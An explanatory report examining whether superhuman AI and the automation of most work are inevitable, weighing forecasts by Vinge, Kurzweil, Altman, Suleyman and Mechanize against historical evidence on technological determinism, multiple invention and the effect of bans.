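# Is AI Progress Inevitable? The Forecast of Superhuman AI at Work Across the Economy and the Physical World

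## What is claimed and by whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as using language, recognising objects, planning and solving problems. Since the 1960s some researchers have forecast that these machines will overtake people, and in recent years the heads of large AI companies have publicly made similar forecasts. The usual version today is that AI progress cannot be stopped, and that AI will exceed human abilities and then do most of the work in the economy, including physical work.

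### Three claims that can come apart

The forecast contains three claims that people often state together, but any one of them could be true while the other two are false.

The claim that nobody can stop AI from advancing does not imply that AI will exceed human abilities or take over most work. Every government could try to halt AI research and fail, and models could still stop improving at the level of a useful office assistant because researchers run out of ways to improve them.

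Suppose a laboratory builds a system that reasons better than any living scientist, and governments respond with a treaty that ends further development and limits the system to medical research. AI would have exceeded human abilities, but people would have stopped its advance and would still do nearly all the work.

The claim about work could also be true on its own. If governments froze AI at the level of an ordinary competent employee, no machine would do anything better than a skilled person can. Firms could still give most jobs to software and robots if these cost less than human workers.

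These cases are artificial, and in practice the claims support each other. A machine that beat people at everything would probably end up doing much of the work, and the profit from that work is a large part of why developers would keep developing AI. But each claim needs a different kind of evidence. A model's proof of a hard theorem is evidence about AI's abilities, but it doesn't help us decide whether governments could have prevented the model's development or whether a robot can repair a boiler.

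### How the technology works

Most current forecasts concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The core of each model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, and often images and other data. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text sensibly, which takes a good deal of knowledge and some skill at reasoning.

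Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on practice problems. A person or another program scores each attempt at a problem, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This use of scored practice, called reinforcement learning, works best on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and clearly, such as writing code that must pass tests. Developers don't write the resulting skills in by hand, which is partly why they often learn what a new model can do only by testing it.

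All this takes compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. In practice that means specialised chips, the buildings that house them and a great deal of electricity. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave the rule of thumb that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly compute and data. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds about the same amount of intelligence, so going from 10 units to 100 gains as much as going from 1 to 10 but takes ten times the resources. The rule is loose because "intelligence" has no agreed unit here, but it explains why arguments about AI's future so often become arguments about money and chips. Altman also estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.

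An AI agent is a model that takes actions as well as answering questions. Software gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs. The model chooses a step, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model finishes or gets stuck. To do physical work, an agent also needs a body and sensors.

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. Writers define AGI very differently. The political scientists Fisher and Severini, in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), use the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), reserve it for AI that can perform all human cognitive skills better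 than the smartest humans, which is close to what others call superintelligence. Two people who give the same date for AGI may therefore be forecasting quite different systems.

### Who has made the claims

Forecasts of runaway technology are older than computers. Fisher and Severini trace them to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". Adams later predicted that by 2025 or earlier the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".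 He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its usual name, the singularity, in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry lists this as the earliest known use of the word in this sense. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vinge wrote, and the singularity was the point past which the world would go "far beyond our understanding". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) added that nobody could prevent it: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance brings such a great economic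 and military advantage that a country which forbids it merely lets someone else get there first.

With his "if," Vinge allowed that the singularity might be technically impossible. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 could be ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and progress in hardware might level off before closing the gap. So he was more confident that people would not stop AI than that it could be built. When a critic pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, Vinge replied that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote less about work, but he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until technological unemployment finally came true.

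Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he kept to his date of around 2045 for the singularity. He bases both predictions on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. Vinge used "singularity" to mean the creation of minds greater than ours, but Kurzweil means a merger in which people connect their brains to computing power millions of times greater than biology gave them, after which it would be hard to say whether AI had exceeded human abilities or joined them. Fisher and Severini note that he has called the singularity our "destiny", a word that has led critics to accuse him of religious argument.

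By around 2020 the forecast had moved from futurists to people building the systems. Altman told the *New York Times* in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible," a remark that Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, treats as a Silicon Valley mantra. Altman's essay "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021) takes its title from the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In it he wrote that "technological progress follows an exponential curve" and, as Fisher and Severini quote him, called the coming future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". His view on work is milder than that language suggests. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected both "whole classes of jobs going away" and people finding new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution.

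Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. The first chapter of the book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar is titled "Containment Is Not Possible". They use "containment" to mean the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps even close down a technology, and they wrote that "from where we stand today" it appears to be out of reach for AI and synthetic biology. In 2023 they also expected AI to match people at "a very wide range of tasks" within three years. Suleyman recalls telling a room of technology executives that AI would replace "intellectual manual labor" over the next few decades, "long before robots replace physical labor".

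The boldest claim about work comes from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs. In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), they wrote that autonomous agents which fully substitute for human labour "will inevitably be created", and that we will eventually see "the automation of virtually all human jobs". They explicitly include physical jobs. They think developers will not stop at tools that merely help people, because a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are standing in, while a thousand humanoid robots could clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers.

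The Mechanize version requires AI only to match human workers, so a robot that cleans a room as well as a person would satisfy it. The essay's wording is less certain than its headline. Barnett and colleagues write that AIs which replace workers "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable", which draws a certain conclusion from a premise they call only likely. They give no date, and they allow that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology even when they cannot prevent it. They also have a business interest in the outcome, which they disclose by ending the essay with a notice that the company is hiring.

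### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini sort the people in this debate into two camps. Transformationalists hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society. Skeptics, a looser group, doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how certain its members are.

Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and Fisher and Severini put Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman and Suleyman in this group. Weak transformationalists think it likely. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that it depends on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and that neither is guaranteed. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but fit a different curve to past data. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, thinks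 growth follows an S-curve, speeding up and then leveling off, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of the curve for endless growth. Strong skeptics, such as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, think that such forecasts cannot be made meaningfully, or that nearer-term questions should come first. Fisher and Severini see similar doubts in the economist Daron Acemoglu, who declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

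The scheme is useful because it separates how much change someone expects from how sure they are of it. Some placements are debatable. Suleyman and Bhaskar express much less than certainty when they write "it appears" and "seemingly inevitable", and say there is nothing they want more than to be proven wrong about containment. Weak and strong views also don't always rest on separate evidence. When Bostrom estimated in 2014 how soon human-level AI might come, he set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and used surveys of experts. But Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, so the answers may partly reflect the ideas Bostrom meant to avoid.

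Fisher and Severini conclude more broadly that the dispute is philosophical. They argue that it depends on whether non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation speeds up or slows down over the long run, and that none of these can be settled by scientific proof. This is persuasive for predictions with no end date, but less so for predictions about AI's abilities or its share of the work over a stated period, because researchers can set people and machines the same task and count who does which jobs. One of Fisher and Severini's own examples suggests that measurement can test a forecast of this kind. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of people, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

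### Fear, hope and control

People who think AI can't be stopped disagree about whether they want it. Vinge thought the singularity was unpreventable and that the age after it could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. He hoped at most for some freedom to set the initial conditions. Altman, by Lovely's account, also regards extinction by AI as a real possibility. Barnett and colleagues think full automation is just as unstoppable, but they write that "We should be glad."

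Others expect great benefits from AI and think people can steer its development. The engineer Eric Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming soon, but argued that rules or physical confinement would let people use the machines' results safely. Suleyman belongs partly in this group. He expects AI to create wealth on a scale never seen before, and a later chapter of his book is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". As Mitcham and Fuchs recount in a review, he sets out ten steps towards containment, beginning with far more money for safety engineering. Some of the people most afraid of AI think it can be stopped altogether. Lovely, for one, argues that technology is the product of human choices.

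This makes it risky to infer a belief in inevitability from someone's hopes or fears. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compared texts by people who fear extinction, accelerationists who want AI developed as fast as possible, and critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance and bias. They concluded that all three groups present the technology's path as predetermined. They name Bostrom among those who call AGI unavoidable, whereas Fisher and Severini report that he calls it only probable. Some of their own evidence fits their conclusion poorly. In the text they chose to represent those who fear extinction, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI development, which would be pointless if nothing could halt it. In their accelerationist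 text, the investor Marc Andreessen attacks regulators as obstacles to progress, which implies that regulators can slow it.

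## What "inevitable" can mean

People who call AI inevitable may mean that it is possible, that someone will discover how to make it, that someone will build it, that it will be widely used, that it will arrive by a certain date, or that it will take a certain form. People often switch between these meanings without noticing, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The steam engine was possible and known for well over a thousand years before it did much to change how people worked. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven machine in antiquity, which *Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), treats as an expensive toy. An engine that could drive a mill economically needed large and fairly accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder in the eighteenth century.

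A technology can also fail to spread even when people are able to make it. Heilbroner's example is the system of interchangeable parts, which appeared first in France and then independently in England. It didn't spread in either country, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition to hinder it.

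Even a technology that spreads everywhere can look different from place to place. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, the historian Thomas Hughes (1991) compared the electricity supplies of London and Chicago in the early twentieth century. Chicago had one cheap, unified system with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 utilities and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might use one kind of electricity for making toast and another for a reading lamp. British engineers and equipment were good. Hughes attributed the difference to Parliament, whose laws kept electrical systems small by protecting the powers of old local authorities.

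The same questions need separate answers for AI. Physics and computer science determine whether a machine could outthink people. Whether anyone will build one also depends on money and politics, and a government could still keep the finished machine out of ordinary use. When Altman says that technology "happens because it is possible," he treats the answer to the first question as if it settled the second.

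### Three claims about prevention

The claim that nobody can stop a technology is about what would happen if people tried. Eventual inevitability means that someone will build the technology at some time, whatever anyone does to prevent it. Near-term inevitability is the same claim with a deadline, such as ten years. A conditional forecast is a prediction that something will happen if no one acts effectively to prevent it.

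The conditional forecast is much weaker than the other two. A doctor can warn that an infection will kill a patient if untreated without predicting that the patient will die. Similarly, someone can expect superintelligence by 2035 if present trends continue and also think a treaty would prevent it.

Forecasts that extend a trend are usually conditional, whether or not the forecaster says so. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) discusses a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems reach the singularity by repeatedly improving themselves. Ishizaki and Sugiyama state that the model assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička objects that this is highly unlikely in the real world, where technology develops inside a society that reacts to it. The assumption is harmless when the forecaster states it openly. But it is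 a mistake to repeat the result without the assumption, because a model that excludes interference can't be evidence that interference would fail.

People also argue as if "eventually" meant "soon". Barnett and colleagues follow their claim that fully autonomous agents will inevitably be created with the claim that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. The first claim has no date, but the second is persuasive only if the others are close behind. If a rival would finish two years later, a developer who holds back achieves little, but if the rival would need forty years, holding back changes the world in which most people alive today spend the rest of their lives. The two options also leave out a third, trying to stop the others as well.

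Believing that a technology is inevitable can help make it so. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. If officials think they can't prevent a technology, they won't try, and it will arrive on schedule. That would confirm the conditional forecast, but it wouldn't show what a serious attempt at prevention could have done.

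### Does technology follow its own path?

An older argument about technological determinism underlies these claims. Technological determinism is the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both, with little room for choice. In *Introductory essay*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) find a partial truth in determinism as a theory of society, since technology does change how people live together. They more firmly reject determinism as a theory of technology, which holds that technical change happens independently and then affects society from outside. The inevitability of AI depends mostly on this second theory, because people could be free not to build a machine even if it would completely transform society.

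Heilbroner gave the best-known defence of a fixed path. He thought that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because technology has "one and only one grand avenue of advance", and that no society can reach nuclear power before it has gone through electricity. As evidence he cited independent inventors making the same discovery, the rarity of sudden leaps, and his sense that technical progress is broadly predictable. He supposed that many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead, though he admitted that some past predictions had been ludicrous. He gave two reasons for such an order: people can hardly build what goes beyond the knowledge of their time, and they need industries able to make the parts, which must slowly build up skill and capital.

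Heilbroner, the most cited determinist in this debate, thought the advance of technology depended on what people did. His claim concerns only the order of inventions, and he denied that anyone could draw up "future timetables of technical discovery". The claim also applies only to societies interested in developing productive technology. He thought technology seemed to advance by itself mainly under "high capitalism and low socialism", when markets had released the forces of technical change and the means of controlling them were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public gained far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

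Heilbroner later softened even this view. According to Martin's review of the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, Heilbroner moved back towards a "soft determinism" in which technology and society act on each other. The change was probably smaller than it seems, because he had already recommended soft determinism in 1967 when discussing how machines affect social relations.

Hughes offered a middle position with the idea of technological momentum, which holds that successful systems grow harder to change as they age. The Society Pages, a sociology website, attributes this to people investing "materially in factories and emotionally in careers". On this view a technology gains its apparent inevitability over time, so the same system might be easy to redirect in its first decade and very hard in its fifth. Momentum can also run out. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*,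 by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's account past the momentum phase, when large systems may be reconfigured, contested or decline. For AI, the timing of any attempt at control would matter, since every new data centre and every career spent on AI adds to the resistance.

MacKenzie and Wajcman go further and argue that social conditions shape technology from the start, a position called the social shaping of technology. They retell Hughes's study of the German chemical firm I. G. Farben, which learned to combine hydrogen with other substances at high pressure to make ammonia, then wood alcohol and finally gasoline from coal. The American firm Du Pont made the first two products the same way but didn't go on to gasoline, even though the sequence looks natural in hindsight. I. G. Farben took that last step because the German government wanted to be independent of foreign raw materials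 in wartime.

MacKenzie and Wajcman also argue that early accidents can have lasting effects, because engineers keep improving whatever people already use. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout kept the keys of mechanical typewriters from jamming and survived long after that problem disappeared. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence that another layout is better is weak, and MacKenzie and Wajcman accept this. The example still suggests that early accidents can determine which design people use when several are about equally good or nobody can tell which is best, though it doesn't show that people get stuck with bad technology.

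Technical change can still be hard to stop. MacKenzie and Wajcman write that market competition makes it "inevitable", since a firm that doesn't change may not survive. They attribute this pressure to institutions, which can differ. In 1965, for example, Soviet planners tied managers' rewards more closely to profit but kept setting prices centrally. Managers therefore earned most by making old products whose costs had fallen, and innovation slowed.

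### Why the scale matters

Martin reports that the political scientist Bruce Bimber found three ideas under the label "technological determinism": that efficiency has become a goal independent of ethics and politics, that technology causes social practices, and that nobody can foresee technology's effects. Bimber argued that only the second is really technological determinism, and Martin adds that it is hard to find a historian of technology who accepts it. Jedlička, citing a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, divides determinism more loosely into strong and weak forms. In the strong form, technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technology still plays the larger part.

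How plausible determinism looks depends heavily on the scale of history being examined. Martin notes that Heilbroner studied broad trends while most of the other contributors studied particular cases, and that one of them, Thomas Misa, found determinism hard to sustain once he looked at the details. Both can be right, because local accidents tend to average out over several centuries and many countries, and competition puts pressure on those who fall behind. But within one city or one decade, a single law can decide the outcome, as it did for London's electricity.

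This suggests that "someone will eventually build machines that can reason as well as people" is more likely to be inevitable than "an American company will sell a system that replaces office workers by 2030". The second statement specifies a place, a form and a date, and people could influence each of these even if they can't change the general direction. Laws and treaties mostly operate at this smaller scale, which makes determinism hard to apply to policy.

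### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) carefully states a general version of eventual inevitability, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The condition is about research in general, so it would still hold under a ban on AI research alone, as long as work on chips, mathematics and neuroscience continued.

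Bostrom argues that a neglected capability gets easier to reach as the surrounding science and technology improve. Researchers may reach it indirectly, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. On this view, research funding affects when people gain a capability, but not whether they do.

Bostrom also described two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. Permanent restraint towards AI would be an example of the second case. The conjecture can't prove that such restraint is impossible, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed this. He allowed that the idea could be plausible without being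 strictly true.

The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines, so it doesn't favour today's neural networks over other designs. Obtaining a capability also does not mean that people will use it "in a particular way or even that it will be used at all". So even if the conjecture is true, it gives no reason to expect that AI will do most of the work.

### How much time a leaky ban could buy

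A simple calculation shows how little eventual inevitability reveals about the next few decades. Suppose that governments ban a technology, and that each year there is a 2% chance that someone builds it anyway. The chance that the ban survives one year is 0.98, and the chance that it survives T years is 0.98 multiplied by itself T times. The chance that someone has built the technology by then is what remains:

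1 − (1 − 0.02)^T

If the yearly chance is 20%, 0.20 replaces 0.02. Both rates are invented for illustration.

| Time since the ban | Chance that someone has built it, at 2% a year | Chance that someone has built it, at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 89% |
| 50 years | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 100 years | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Median time until someone builds it | about 34 years | about 3 years |

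The chance approaches certainty in both columns, so the technology is eventually inevitable either way. But a measure that cut the yearly chance from 20% to 2% would delay the median date by about 31 years. Someone with forty years left to live would then have a 45% chance of never seeing the technology, compared with almost none at 20%. Eventual inevitability therefore doesn't settle whether control matters within a lifetime, which is what most people asking about AI want to know.

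The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never changes, which is unlikely. It could rise as chips get cheaper and knowledge spreads. If it started at 2% and doubled every ten years, the median would fall from about 34 years to 21, and the technology would almost certainly exist after fifty years. The yearly chance could also fall if inspectors got better or interest faded. If it started at 2% and halved every ten years, the chance that anyone would ever build the technology would level off at about 33%. Whether a small yearly chance adds up to near certainty therefore depends on how it changes over time. Bostrom's argument that neglected technologies get easier to build is a reason to expect a rise, and a defender of permanent restraint has to explain why enforcement would keep up.

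### Which claims can be tested

A conditional forecast with a date is fairly easy to test if its condition holds. If nobody interferes and the date passes without the technology, the forecast was wrong, but effective government intervention would leave it untested. Researchers can also test claims about a technology's form by comparing places with similar knowledge, as Hughes did with London and Chicago. Every lasting difference counts against a single path. A society that developed a later stage without the earlier ones would be evidence against Heilbroner's fixed order.

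No observation on any particular date can refute eventual inevitability, since its defenders can always ask for more time, but evidence can make it less believable. If a ban had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have only a 13% chance of lasting a century, so a century of success would suggest a lower rate. It would be little evidence against a rate of 0.2%, under which a ban lasts that long about 82% of the time. A sustained fall in the number of serious attempts would be stronger evidence against eventual inevitability, which depends on the risk persisting. The completion conjecture is just as hard to refute. It would become less believable if people left a valuable capability, known to be feasible, undeveloped for a very long time while the rest of science advanced. Proof that a machine is physically impossible would refute the claim that someone will build it, but not the conjecture,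 which covers only possible technologies.

Near-term inevitability is the riskiest version of the claim, because it means the technology will arrive within a stated period despite any effort to prevent it. A missed deadline alone would not refute the claim that prevention will fail, since the engineering may have been harder than expected. Stronger evidence against it would be that several groups had the knowledge, money and motive to build the technology in time, but stopped because of efforts to prevent it.

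## The argument from inventions made more than once

The founders of Mechanize support their forecast of full automation with an argument from the history of invention. In outline, the argument of Barnett and colleagues has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so nobody can build it before those exist.
2. Once the earlier technologies exist, the new one soon follows, and several people often invent it independently.
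3. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies when they face similar problems.
4. Therefore humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and the same way, whatever anyone chooses.

They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from the valley floor. Their claim goes further than Heilbroner's. He also thought inventions come in a fixed order, but only in societies that want to produce more.

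### What has to come first

The premise that inventions depend on earlier advances is the safest of the three. Nobody can make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. The transistor, the tiny switch in every computer chip, is a more recent example. Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, but as Brian Potter notes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), it was almost certainly impossible to build a working version with the materials of the time. Bell Labs filed its own patent in 1948.

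People often draw this dependence as a "tech tree", in which each invention unlocks others. In Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes a project to map the real tech tree and traces the idea to a 1980 board game.

But dependence between inventions rules out only some orders. If ten inventions need electricity and nothing else, electricity must come first, but the ten can then follow in any of 3,628,800 orders, and some might never be invented. To conclude from these dependencies that technology follows a fixed path, Barnett and colleagues also need evidence that people take each step soon after it becomes possible.

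### Inventors who arrived together

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain independently built jet engines and, by the essay's dates, first ran them a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought almost identical telephone designs to the US patent office. The office recorded Bell's application as its fifth filing of the day and Gray's preliminary notice as its thirty-ninth.

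The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in a 1922 article called "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues quote his earlier statement that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining, but they mostly discuss the accumulation of knowledge and tools. Investigators' attention leaves more room for choice, because it depends partly on what people fund and permit.

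Some cases on the 1922 list also fit poorly with the idea that inventions come quickly. The list includes Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which he published in the 1860s and three botanists rediscovered in 1900. The rediscovery is good evidence that someone else would have found the result, but it came about 35 years later.

A list of inventions made more than once can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that try to count both. Structural biologists deposit almost all their protein models in a shared database before publication, and more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins there. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patents. Potter got a far higher figure by starting with about 190 historic inventions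 from 1800 to 1970. More than one person had seriously attempted or plausibly described 105 of them, and more than one had succeeded or come close on 72 (38%).

Importance probably explains much of the difference, since more people pursue a discovery that they expect to matter. Clancy calculates that if an idea's first discoverer drops it and someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, it is only 12%. Clancy concludes that central discoveries are fairly likely to be made without their first discoverer, but the smaller ones that branch off from them are not. The discoveries most likely to be lost are those whose importance people see only afterwards.

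### How long inventions wait

Potter also tested whether inventions appear soon after they become possible. He asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, when someone could first have built a working example of each invention, useful or not. *How long do we wait for new inventions*, by the investment firm Marcellus, quotes Claude's answer that a motivated team could have built an aeroplane in the late 1880s, after engineers had made petrol engines light enough. The Wright brothers first flew theirs in 1903.

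Of the 166 inventions that Claude dated, 64% appeared within 50 years of their earliest plausible date, while 18% took more than a century. The waits were much shorter after 1900. Potter treats the dates as an AI's best guesses. In extracts from (Roughly) Daily's *Great inventions are never, and great discoveries are seldom*, he suggests that some late inventions, such as barbed wire, appeared only once people needed them. Others, such as the safety pin, might have been useful much earlier if anyone had thought of them.

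These figures probably make invention look more reliable than it is, because the sample contains only things that somebody eventually invented. The list can't include a useful device that has been possible since 1800 but that nobody has thought of, though its wait would be among the longest. A determinist can reply that if there were many such devices, inventors would keep finding them, and long-delayed inventions would still be common. But in Potter's data, 29 of the 30 inventions that waited more than a century date from before 1900.

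### Inventors who share a world

Hall and Héroult didn't know of each other's work, but they belonged to the same scientific world. Merton thought the isolated "Robinson Crusoe of science" was a figment, and that multiple discoveries happen because even scientists who are far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces.

The determinist can accept all of this, because the argument requires inventors to be replaceable, and shared knowledge makes them so. But then the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Héroult's work suggests that the world would have had the aluminium process without Hall. It doesn't show whether a society with different schools, industries and interests would have had it too, because the two men worked in such similar societies.

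Wars and political divisions provide a rough test of what happens when people share less. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which cut many links between scientists on opposing sides. The titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. Mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems.

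A determinist would say that these differences are in minor details, and some evidence supports this. American mathematicians cited far more Soviet work after the Cold War, but it isn't clear that the quality of their own work changed much. Perhaps the most important ideas had already crossed the border or had been discovered on both sides.

### Societies without contact

Societies that had no contact would be a better test. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, Aztec civilisation had developed separately from Spain's for more than 10,000 years. Both societies nevertheless had irrigated farms, street grids around central squares, the concept of zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and professional armies.

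Critics reply that the essay picks out similarities and leaves out important differences. The Spaniards had ships that could cross an ocean and the Aztecs didn't, which greatly affected both societies. The similarities are also very general. Barnett and colleagues themselves note that people wrote on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. Even if most complex societies eventually develop writing, we can't predict from that when they will do it, what their scripts will look like or who will be allowed to learn them.

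Some complex societies never developed writing. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, part of a series on technological contingency and the future of AI, gives the example of Cahokia, a dominant, hierarchical society. A determinist might answer that Cahokia wasn't a real technological civilisation. Maas compares this reply to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone defends a claim about all Scotsmen by disowning any who don't fit it. If a society must have cities, monuments and armies to count as a civilisation, then all civilisations converge on them by definition.

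Surviving evidence can mislead in the same way. In the second century, the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar. Lightning burned them down, and little evidence of their builders' skill remains.

The determinist's best answer is that only the societies and inventions that led towards the industrial revolution tell us much about modern technology, because competition and markets have guided invention far more strongly since then. Maas takes this seriously but replies that scholars disagree about whether coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement caused the industrial revolution, so we can't use the rule to tell which earlier inventions count. Maas would admit evidence from all complex societies and then decide how much weight each case deserves. This seems right, but many cases will deserve little weight here. For example, the stick charts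 of Marshall Islands navigators are evidence that there is more than one way to find a route at sea, but they are little help in predicting what rival companies will do with a profitable computer program.

Modern industry spread around the world from one region before any isolated society could develop it, so neither side can check whether a society that industrialized independently would have built the same machines in the same order.

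### Movable type and decisive individuals

Critics of the essay also cite the history of printing. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was hard to use with a script of thousands of characters. It changed Europe much faster because the alphabet there was small. A determinist can answer that printing eventually became widespread anyway, and that computers now set Chinese type easily. This is a fair defence of eventual inevitability, but a determinist who makes it concedes that the same invention can have very different effects in different places for hundreds of years.

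Another objection is that individuals can change the course of history. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, and a different judgement might have led to nuclear war. This counts against the essay's broad claim that the course of civilisation is already fixed, but less against the claim that the order of inventions is fixed, because Petrov helped decide whether civilisation would survive rather than what survivors would invent.

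Clancy argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that people can probably have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually. I think the evidence fits this view better than the essay's claim of "roughly the same order". The difference matters in practice because people could not deliberately advance some technologies ahead of others if the order were fixed, and Drago argues in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, that they can.

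### What follows for AI

Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple neural network in the late 1950s, but many researchers lost interest after a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out its limits. Apart from a revival in the 1980s, most of the field preferred other methods until 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. For most of that time, few people could see how important neural networks would become, so they were the kind of idea that Clancy considers fragile.

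The determinist can answer that this neglect caused little delay, because the computers of 1980 were far too weak for today's models. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Barnett and colleagues don't show their calculation, and one model is a small sample, but it is plausible that a lack of compute held back such models. Even so, the date still depended on human choices. Nvidia built its early business on graphics chips for video games, and without that market the necessary compute might have arrived later.

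Once one developer had shown that an approach worked, others followed quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. OpenAI hadn't published its full method, but competitors learned from its announcement that the approach was worth pursuing. The two models are therefore weak evidence of independent discovery, but they are good evidence that one laboratory can't keep such an advance to itself for long.

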